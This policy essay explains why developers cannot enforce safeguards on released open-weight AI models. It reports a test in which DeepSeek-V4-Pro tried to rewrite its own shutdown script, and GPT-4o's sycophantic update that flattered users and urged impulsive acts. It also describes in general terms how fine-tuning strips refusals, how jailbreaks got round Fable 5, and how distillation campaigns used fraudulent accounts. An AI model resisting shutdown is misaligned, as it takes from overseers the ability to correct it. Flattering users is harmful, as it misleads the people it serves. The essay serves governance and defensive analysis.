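# Why safeguards on frontier AI models are hard to enforce after release

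## Weights, release and where safeguards sit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Their developers give them safeguards, measures meant to keep people from using a model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Many of the best-known models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, run only on servers under a company's control, and people use them through a website or an app. Other developers publish the model itself as files that anyone can download. The developer cannot recall those files, and some safeguards run only on the developer's servers and are not included in the download. How much protection remains depends on what the files contain and where each safeguard sits.

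### What a model's weights are

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. When a user types a question, the program splits the text into small pieces called tokens, converts these into numbers, and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour, and developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

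Training sets these numbers, which start out random. The developer runs the model on text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the error is L = −log p, and each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w measures how strongly the error responds to that weight and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens the model can write grammatical prose, state facts, and do a good deal of chemistry and programming. Nobody enters these abilities by hand, and no part of the file is labelled "chemistry". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first phase, called pretraining, and that removing knowledge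 afterwards is hard.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. Developers use it to make a raw text predictor follow instructions, and for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing what it knows. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of their own choosing. A law firm might do this to get contracts in its house style, but someone else might do it to remove the refusals, which is possible because the model learned them through training. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs this way as minimal. They add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

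A person who has downloaded a model has the weights, and usually some code for running them and some documentation. With suitable hardware, they can run the model without any connection to its developer. They can also copy it, change it and pass it on. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory, so running it requires a cluster of specialised chips, bought or rented. Other open models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

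### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves that term for models released with their training data and training code, so that others can study how the developer made them and repeat the work. One example is OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

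Without the training data, outsiders have a harder time checking what hazardous material a model was trained on. Users can still do almost as much with the model, because the weights are enough to run and retrain it.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests and receive answers. Some models are only hosted, but many open-weight models are both hosted and downloadable. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as offering both options. Amazon's customers can use its Ergo model through Amazon's cloud, or download it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and run it on their own machines (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Sometimes the hosted version comes first. Moonshot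 opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API users on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until it published them, Moonshot could still have decided to keep the model hosted only.

### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another in which one form of filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

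Other safeguards are added to the weights through training. The most common is refusal training. Developers can also try unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. Data filtering, refusal training and unlearning are all model-level safeguards, which means that any effect they have is part of the weights and is copied with them.

Service-level safeguards are those a provider runs around the model, including filters on user inputs and model outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of use over time. None of these are in the weights. A developer can publish a filter as a separate program alongside the model. Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they point out that a user with the model can trivially switch the filter off, so they leave filters out of their catalogue of technical safeguards for open-weight models.

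Permissive licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek uses for most of its models, let people use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions. Custom licences add restrictions. Lambert lists the acceptable-use policies in the licences of Meta's Llama and Muse models. He also cites the licence of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which requires a security review for businesses above a $10 billion threshold. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms, and they are hard to enforce once copies of a model are in circulation. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use. Criminal law applies to users regardless of the licence.

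### One request by two routes

Suppose someone wants a model to write software for breaking into a hospital's network. To use a hosted model, they must first sign in, accept a usage policy and, with some providers, prove who they are. A filter, often a smaller model trained to detect misuse, then checks the request, and if the filter flags it, the main model never receives it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because it has been trained to decline such requests. It may also be bad at the task if the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also keep records, so staff who notice a series of similar requests can close the account and tighten the filters for every user at once. Providers differ in how many of these measures they use and how strictly they apply them.

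A user who runs a downloaded copy on their own machine needs no account, and no filter checks the request unless they have installed one. The first obstacle is refusal training, which may already be gone. Other people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report, and have shared the results. Data filtering still leaves gaps in the model's knowledge, which the user would have to fill from another source. Nobody logs the exchange. The licence and the criminal law still forbid the break-in, but no one who could enforce them sees it being planned.

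Many people fall between these two cases because they use an open-weight model through an intermediary, such as a cloud provider that runs its own copy. The intermediary can add filters and account checks, but a user who dislikes them can use the same weights elsewhere.

In a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek acknowledged that the guardrails on its servers do not come with the weights, and said it will therefore test without them every model it plans to publish (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Yicai). DeepSeek had commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). In one test, the model tried to rewrite a script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. This tested the model's own conduct, with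 no malicious user involved, so it is at best a rough guide to how well the same guardrails stop misuse.

The refusals built into released weights can be weak from the start. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, tried two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, and their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a program functions by taking it apart, but these refusals did not stop the testing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it helped with offensive operations without refusing. A downloaded model may therefore have no working safeguard against a request like the one about the hospital,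 even before anyone has altered it.

### Who publishes open weights, and how far behind they are

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Hedlin observes that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and names DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and models from Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 4 September, and they were downloaded about 410,000 times within the model's first month, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. Tencent and MiniMax also publish weights.

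American and European developers have been catching up with them. The US start-up Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July 2026, and Meta, which had kept its first Muse Spark model closed, has since published Muse Spark Open. The French company Mistral put the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face in October (Stanciuc, 2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it says ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports (Amazon, 2026).

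All of these trail the best hosted models, by a margin that depends on who measures it and how. One common method is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first hosted model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a combined index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. These comparisons use hosted models that the public can buy access to, and developers may have had stronger ones in-house for some time.

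An average like this hides large differences between tasks. In Amazon's published comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Kimi scores 13.1 and Claude scores 72.6. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

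The main estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, where a short lag is most worrying, is AISI's from July. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that test particular skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and says its set-up probably understates what the open-weight models can do.

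The lag may also have grown since. In April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict in its July estimate when open-weight models will match them. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models, according to The Decoder, which reported the gap in test scores rather than months. AISI regards the lag as preparation time. Network defenders can use the strongest hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run comparable models without the provider's safeguards.

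## What enforcing a safeguard requires

Safeguards can fail even on models that never leave their developer's servers. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. They found none that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but Anthropic still expected that someone would probably find one eventually (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A provider therefore has to plan what it will do after a safeguard fails.

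Enforcement in this sense requires someone to be able to notice a breach, identify who committed it, and stop or reverse it. A breach may be either a use the safeguard was meant to prevent, such as planning the hospital break-in, or the removal of the safeguard itself.

With a hosted model, all three abilities depend on the provider's control of its servers. A company that hosts a model can enforce its usage policy because it controls every point of access, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks, though it admits that this rule hurts it with customers. Identification is often the weak point, because the provider sees only an account, and one person may hold many accounts under false names.

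### The argument in five steps

The case that developers cannot enforce safeguards on released weights runs as follows:

1. Enforcing a safeguard takes all three abilities.
2. Whoever holds a model's weights can switch off its service-level safeguards and alter its model-level ones.
3. Doing so is cheap.
4. Once copies have spread, no party can see how people use them or recall them.
5. So the developer cannot enforce its safeguards against a determined holder.

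OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune these open-weight models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Once copies of a model have spread, a developer that cannot see them in use or recall them lacks two of the three abilities that enforcement requires. It therefore cannot enforce a safeguard on those copies, however hard the safeguard is to remove. This matters because safeguards are easy to remove. If nobody could remove a safeguard, or only at enormous expense, it would keep working without enforcement.

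The definition may be too strict. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that no security system is perfect and that the aim should be to make harm harder to cause. A filter that blocks most harmful requests helps do this even if the provider never learns who sent them. An attacker on a hosted model also has to start again each time the provider closes a gap. But once the weights are released, someone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model once and share the altered copy with others, who then don't have to do that work.

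Many people who hold a copy of a model will never try to disable its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a filter published with the model still gives some protection against accidents and misuse by unskilled people, and that companies can build it into products. The argument that safeguards are hard to enforce therefore applies only to people with a motive to remove them. Their skill matters less, since they can use altered versions that others have already shared.

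The claim that removing a safeguard takes little work is the most open to doubt. It holds for refusal training, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that even fine-tuning meant to resist tampering can be undone within minutes. But if a developer has kept a subject out of the training data, anyone who wants the model to know it has to teach it. The institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering data this way can be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues still expect any safeguard to fail after enough fine-tuning on enough data, so their practical goal is to make removal laborious. They also consider it an open question how well filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

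Hardware adds to the cost, but sometimes only a little. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes.

Some control over open-weight models remains after release. A cloud company that runs such a model can monitor its own customers and cut them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. None of these measures affects a copy on a private machine, where a determined holder would keep it.

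The conclusion applies only to the developer, and only after release. Before release, the developer can still filter the training data, test what a hostile user could do with the model, or decide not to publish the weights, which the institute calls a strong defence against many of the risks. Governments can put duties on developers and on other parties, including hosting sites, cloud providers and users. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the law should require companies to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish it.

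### Withdrawing a model

Sometimes the fault lies in the model itself, and stopping the harm means withdrawing it from everyone. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it had rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its other tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead.

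By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI needed to see how people were using the model, because its tests had missed the fault, and it needed control of the servers to restore the old version. It did not need to identify anyone, because no user had broken a rule.

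OpenAI would not have had that control over gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If those models had contained a similar fault, the company could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast, and put downloads of the larger model from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

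Google ran into this limit in November 2025. It removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, one of its own websites, after the model made a false claim about US senator Marsha Blackburn (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) objected that the removal had not contained the model, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Even if Google had closed every service it ran, the downloaded copies would still have worked.

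### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's release of one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

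*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the government disagreed about the seriousness of the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He likened the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

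On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give any "foreign person" access to it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The requirement therefore covered many users inside the country and some of Anthropic's employees. The essay also doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made the same argument.

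Lutnick's order took effect immediately and did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company could block anyone from using the models, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and so could not identify the people it had to block. The only sure way to comply was to disable both models for every customer, which it did that night.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic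 reopened Fable to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Because Fable is hosted, every user got the new filter as soon as the model came back. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before broad release.

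On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, see the release as a deliberate response to the American order. If a government had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2 two weeks later, the company could have deleted the files from its own pages and closed its service, but customers running the model on their own hardware could have kept using it.

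### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when a model is either on its developer's servers or on a public download page. It is harder to apply to other arrangements, such as the hosted fine-tuning that some providers offer. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps the altered weights on its own servers. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the studies that showed how fine-tuning can undo safeguards used such services. A person can therefore alter a model-level safeguard without holding the weights.

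When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the provider can still enforce its safeguards because it has the training examples, knows which account sent them, and can filter the altered model's outputs or delete the model. Breaches are harder to detect, because innocent fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and the provider has to distinguish it from deliberate attempts to do so.

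A customer may also run a proprietary model on servers that the developer cannot reach. This was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government claimed that Anthropic could control how the military used Claude. On 22 April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" and no longer has access to the model once the Defense Department has deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). An Anthropic employee said in a declaration, reported by AIChief, that a contractor runs the system and that it has no connection to outside networks.

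Anthropic had an obvious interest in telling the court this, but it is consistent with how a disconnected system works. Although the public cannot download these weights, Anthropic can neither detect a breach nor stop one. Enforcement therefore depends more on who controls the machine running the model than on whether the weights are public. Anthropic does know who the customer is, so it can still sue for breach of contract or decline to supply the next model.

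Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads them legally. A developer that does not know about the theft cannot respond. But a thief may keep the weights private to gain an advantage over others, leaving few copies to find. Theft is also a crime in itself, so the police can act before anyone misuses the model. If the thief posts the weights online, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published them.

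In the last case, a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's outputs. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. A single prompt could look harmless, but Anthropic's staff saw huge numbers of variations on the same prompts coming from coordinated accounts. They traced the campaigns to the three companies through network addresses and data attached to the requests, in some cases with help from other firms.

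Anthropic had a harder time stopping the companies. They used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also could not take back the answers the companies had already collected.

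Distillation produces a separate model with its own weights, and the company that trains it decides which safeguards to add. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its models are unlikely to carry over to models distilled from them. If the company that trained the distilled model publishes its weights, people can download abilities that came partly from a hosted model, even though the hosted model's weights never left its provider's servers.

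The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so there was little time to copy it.

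Governments can penalise distillation even where the provider cannot stop it. In April a US House committee advanced a bill to name the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said covert distillation could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Either measure could hurt Moonshot's business and discourage other companies from trying the same thing, but people who had already downloaded K3 would still have it.

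## The open problems of technical AI governance that bear on released weights

Developers and governments need technical tools to help them notice, trace and stop breaches, but many of these tools do not exist yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives a long list of what is missing for AI systems of every kind. Casper and colleagues later made a shorter list for open-weight models alone.

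Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support making and enforcing decisions about AI. These can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between possible rules, or provide a means of enforcing one.

### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the problems in two ways. One is by what people who govern AI need to be able to do, which they call a capacity. There are six:

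- Assessment means evaluating what a system can do and how it affects society.
- Access means being able to use and examine a system, including its internal workings, and to obtain data about it at an acceptable cost to privacy.
- Verification means checking claims about a system, such as a developer's claim that it left certain data out of training.
- Security means protecting a system's parts from unauthorised access, use or tampering.
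- Operationalization means turning principles, laws and policy goals into concrete procedures and technical standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring means keeping track of who develops and uses AI, and with what effects.

The other is by target, the part of an AI system that a capacity applies to. The four targets are data, compute (chips and other hardware), models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). Each of the first four capacities is paired with each target. For example, verification for data includes proving which dataset a developer trained a model on, and verification for compute includes proving where a chip is. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across all four targets.

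Most of the resulting problems apply to both hosted and open-weight models, but six matter especially once weights are public. Only three of those six could have solutions that work when no one controls the model.

### Problems whose solutions could travel with the weights

The most relevant open problem is how to build a model that people can fine-tune for harmless purposes but not for harmful ones. Some researchers have tried to make harmful fine-tuning prohibitively expensive, and others have tried to make models resist learning from harmful data. Reuel and colleagues thought it was too early to know how well these methods hold up. If one did, nobody would have to control how the model was used, because the resistance would be part of every copy.

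Unlearning is hard to calibrate. A method that removes knowledge of a nerve agent should remove the same facts when they are worded differently, but leave ordinary pharmacology intact. It may also fail to carry over to other languages, so that a model unlearns facts in English but can still state them in French. Evaluators need ways to check that the targeted knowledge is gone and that the model has kept its other knowledge.

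Successful unlearning would also persist in released weights, but it would need to be more thorough than in a hosted model. If a hosted model has unlearned something incompletely, a filter may still catch the answer, whereas a downloaded model has no such protection and its holder can try to restore the knowledge. So far, unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by staff at Concordia AI and Z.ai.

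The third problem is proving that a model has a given property. Someone with full access to a model can in principle prove mathematically that it never responds in a certain way to certain inputs. Researchers have used this approach to study the safety of neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, but many of the methods are far too complex to use on today's largest models. A provider that wants to keep its weights private could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs take a lot of computation.

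A proof about published weights would hold for every exact copy, no matter who ran it, but would no longer apply once someone changed the weights. It would therefore help a hospital choose a model but would not stop anyone from altering one.

### Problems whose solutions need someone in control

Researchers want user logs, the records of how people use models, to study the models' effects, and courts may want them as evidence. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, they knew of no provider that had made its logs widely available, even in a form that protected privacy. They point to OpenSAFELY, a British platform on which researchers can analyse patients' health records without seeing the raw data, as a possible template. It is also unclear who should supply the logs when one company builds a product on another's model, since the logs may reveal how the product works.

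Any such arrangement depends on somebody keeping a log, and a person who runs a model at home has no need to.

Another proposal is for providers to detect requests for help that could serve either good or harmful ends, and grant them only to approved users, such as certified security professionals. Reuel and colleagues called these schemes "currently hypothetical". In June 2026, Anthropic decided to offer Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. This was a coarse version of the idea, because it controlled access to a whole model rather than to particular abilities.

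The check has to run somewhere the user cannot remove it, which rules out an ordinary downloaded copy. Developers could encrypt the weights so that they run only after authorised decryption, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale. A model locked this way would also not be open-weight in the usual sense.

Deployment corrections are the steps a developer takes when it finds a fault in a model already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. Reuel and colleagues add that nobody has a good way to shut down a model without disrupting the services that depend on it. Changing a model also makes it harder for scientists to repeat earlier experiments.

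O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. Their first recommendation to frontier developers is to keep control over access.

### One rule applied to two kinds of model

Suppose a government decides that no model released to the public may help anyone break into a hospital's network. Regulators would first have to operationalize the rule, because "help" is too vague to test. They might choose a set of hacking tasks and a maximum score. For a hosted model, testers would measure the service as customers receive it, with its refusals and filters working, and the developer would comply if the score did not exceed the maximum.

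A downloaded model needs a different requirement, because people can run any version of it they manage to make. Let w be the published weights, m a modification, m(w) the model that results, and s its score on the tasks. The requirement is then:

max s(m(w)) ≤ t, over every modification m that costs no more than B

B is a budget for tampering that the regulators have to choose. If B is zero, the rule doesn't account for tampering. If B is unlimited, hardly any model could pass, because a holder could spend whatever it took to teach the model the tasks.

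Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who do not modify weights, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users can run altered copies that a professional team has shared, so the budget B has to reflect the most capable group likely to share its work rather than the typical user. Testers cannot try every modification within that budget, so the highest score they find may understate what the model can be made to do.

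The table shows who would carry out the rest of the work.

| Capacity | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The provider and outside testers test the service before launch and after updates. | The developer and outside testers test the weights before release, with and without tampering. Anyone can test them later, but each derivative model needs its own test. |
| Access | The provider decides whether auditors may see the weights and logs. | Anyone can examine the weights. Logs exist only where an intermediary or user keeps them. |
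| Verification | The provider proves that the service in use is the one that auditors examined. | Holders can check that their copy matches the original, but nobody can make them do so. |
| Security | The provider runs filters, guards the weights against theft and can approve hospitals' own security testers. | The developer builds protections into the weights before release. Intermediaries can add filters to the copies they run. |
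| Operationalization (correcting a failure) | The provider tightens filters, closes accounts or withdraws the model. | The developer publishes a safer version and hosting sites remove the old one. Existing copies still work. |
| Ecosystem monitoring | The provider reports incidents on its own service. | Researchers, hosting sites and authorities piece together what they can from incidents and derivative models. |

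Access is the one capacity that clearly improves when a model's weights are released. Auditors who can only query a hosted model may reach misleading conclusions, and public weights let them examine the model's internals without asking permission. However, they lose a central record of how people use the model.

For verification, Reuel and colleagues sketch a two-stage system. First, the provider loads its whole service, including filters, into secure hardware. After auditors examine the service, the hardware produces a certificate, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user can request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the provider had secretly removed the hospital filter, the certificates would not match. The scheme would be expensive to run, and providers may update their models more often than auditors can examine them. It would not stop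 an attacker with a downloaded copy, because only the attacker would see the certificate.

Incident monitoring is weak for both open-weight and closed models. The OECD and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, each keep a database of AI incidents, but Reuel and colleagues found that both rely on public sources and leave out details such as which safeguards were in place. If someone attacked a hospital with an altered copy of an open-weight model, regulators might not be able to tell from the entry whether the rules on safeguards had failed.

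### What technical tools cannot settle

Even with better tools, regulators would have to make a political decision about B, the tampering budget that a model's safeguards must withstand. A larger budget would keep more dangerous models off the internet, but it would also deny hospitals' security staff some models they could run on their own machines.

Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", by which they mean relying solely on technical fixes for complex social problems that often involve questions of value. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. Some of the tools can also be abused. For example, monitoring AI chips could reveal the private development of very large models, but a government could use the same technology to spy on people who use the hardware legitimately. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all the tools they list are feasible,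 and they write that even a full set of solutions would not solve AI governance.

Some of the remaining work is on preparing society rather than on the models themselves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models will inevitably spread widely, so societies need to build awareness of their risks and resilience to them. For example, a hospital that has patched its systems and tested its backups is better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

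### Sixteen problems specific to open-weight models

Casper and colleagues include a safeguard in their catalogue only if it draws on machine-learning research, applies to open-weight releases and is not trivial for a user to disable. Besides filters, this rules out usage policies, identity checks and the withdrawal of hazardous models. They stress that they are not ranking these measures as less important. Their 16 problems fall into five groups:

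| Group | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | 1. How does the effectiveness of data filtering differ between kinds of harm?<br>2. How can developers extend it to more languages, other media and larger datasets and models?<br>3. How do a model's abilities arise from what is in its training data? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 4. How can unlearning become more tamper-resistant?<br>5. How can developers edit a model's beliefs reliably and with few side effects?<br>6. Can a model resist retrieving harmful information? |
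| Tampering evaluations | 7. What would rigorous benchmarks and test frameworks look like?<br>8. Which modifications should testers use to estimate the worst case?<br>9. How can they identify effective attacks and defences systematically?<br>10. How can they evaluate thousands of models? |
| Staged release | 11. If a developer withholds part of a model, how could attackers extract or copy it, and how can the developer prevent this?<br>12. How can such split models become cheaper and more competitive?<br>13. Are hardware locks or computing on encrypted data practical? |
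| Provenance | 14. How can developers watermark models so that the mark survives common modifications?<br>15. How can researchers trace models' ancestry at scale?<br>16. How practical are proofs of how a developer trained a model? |

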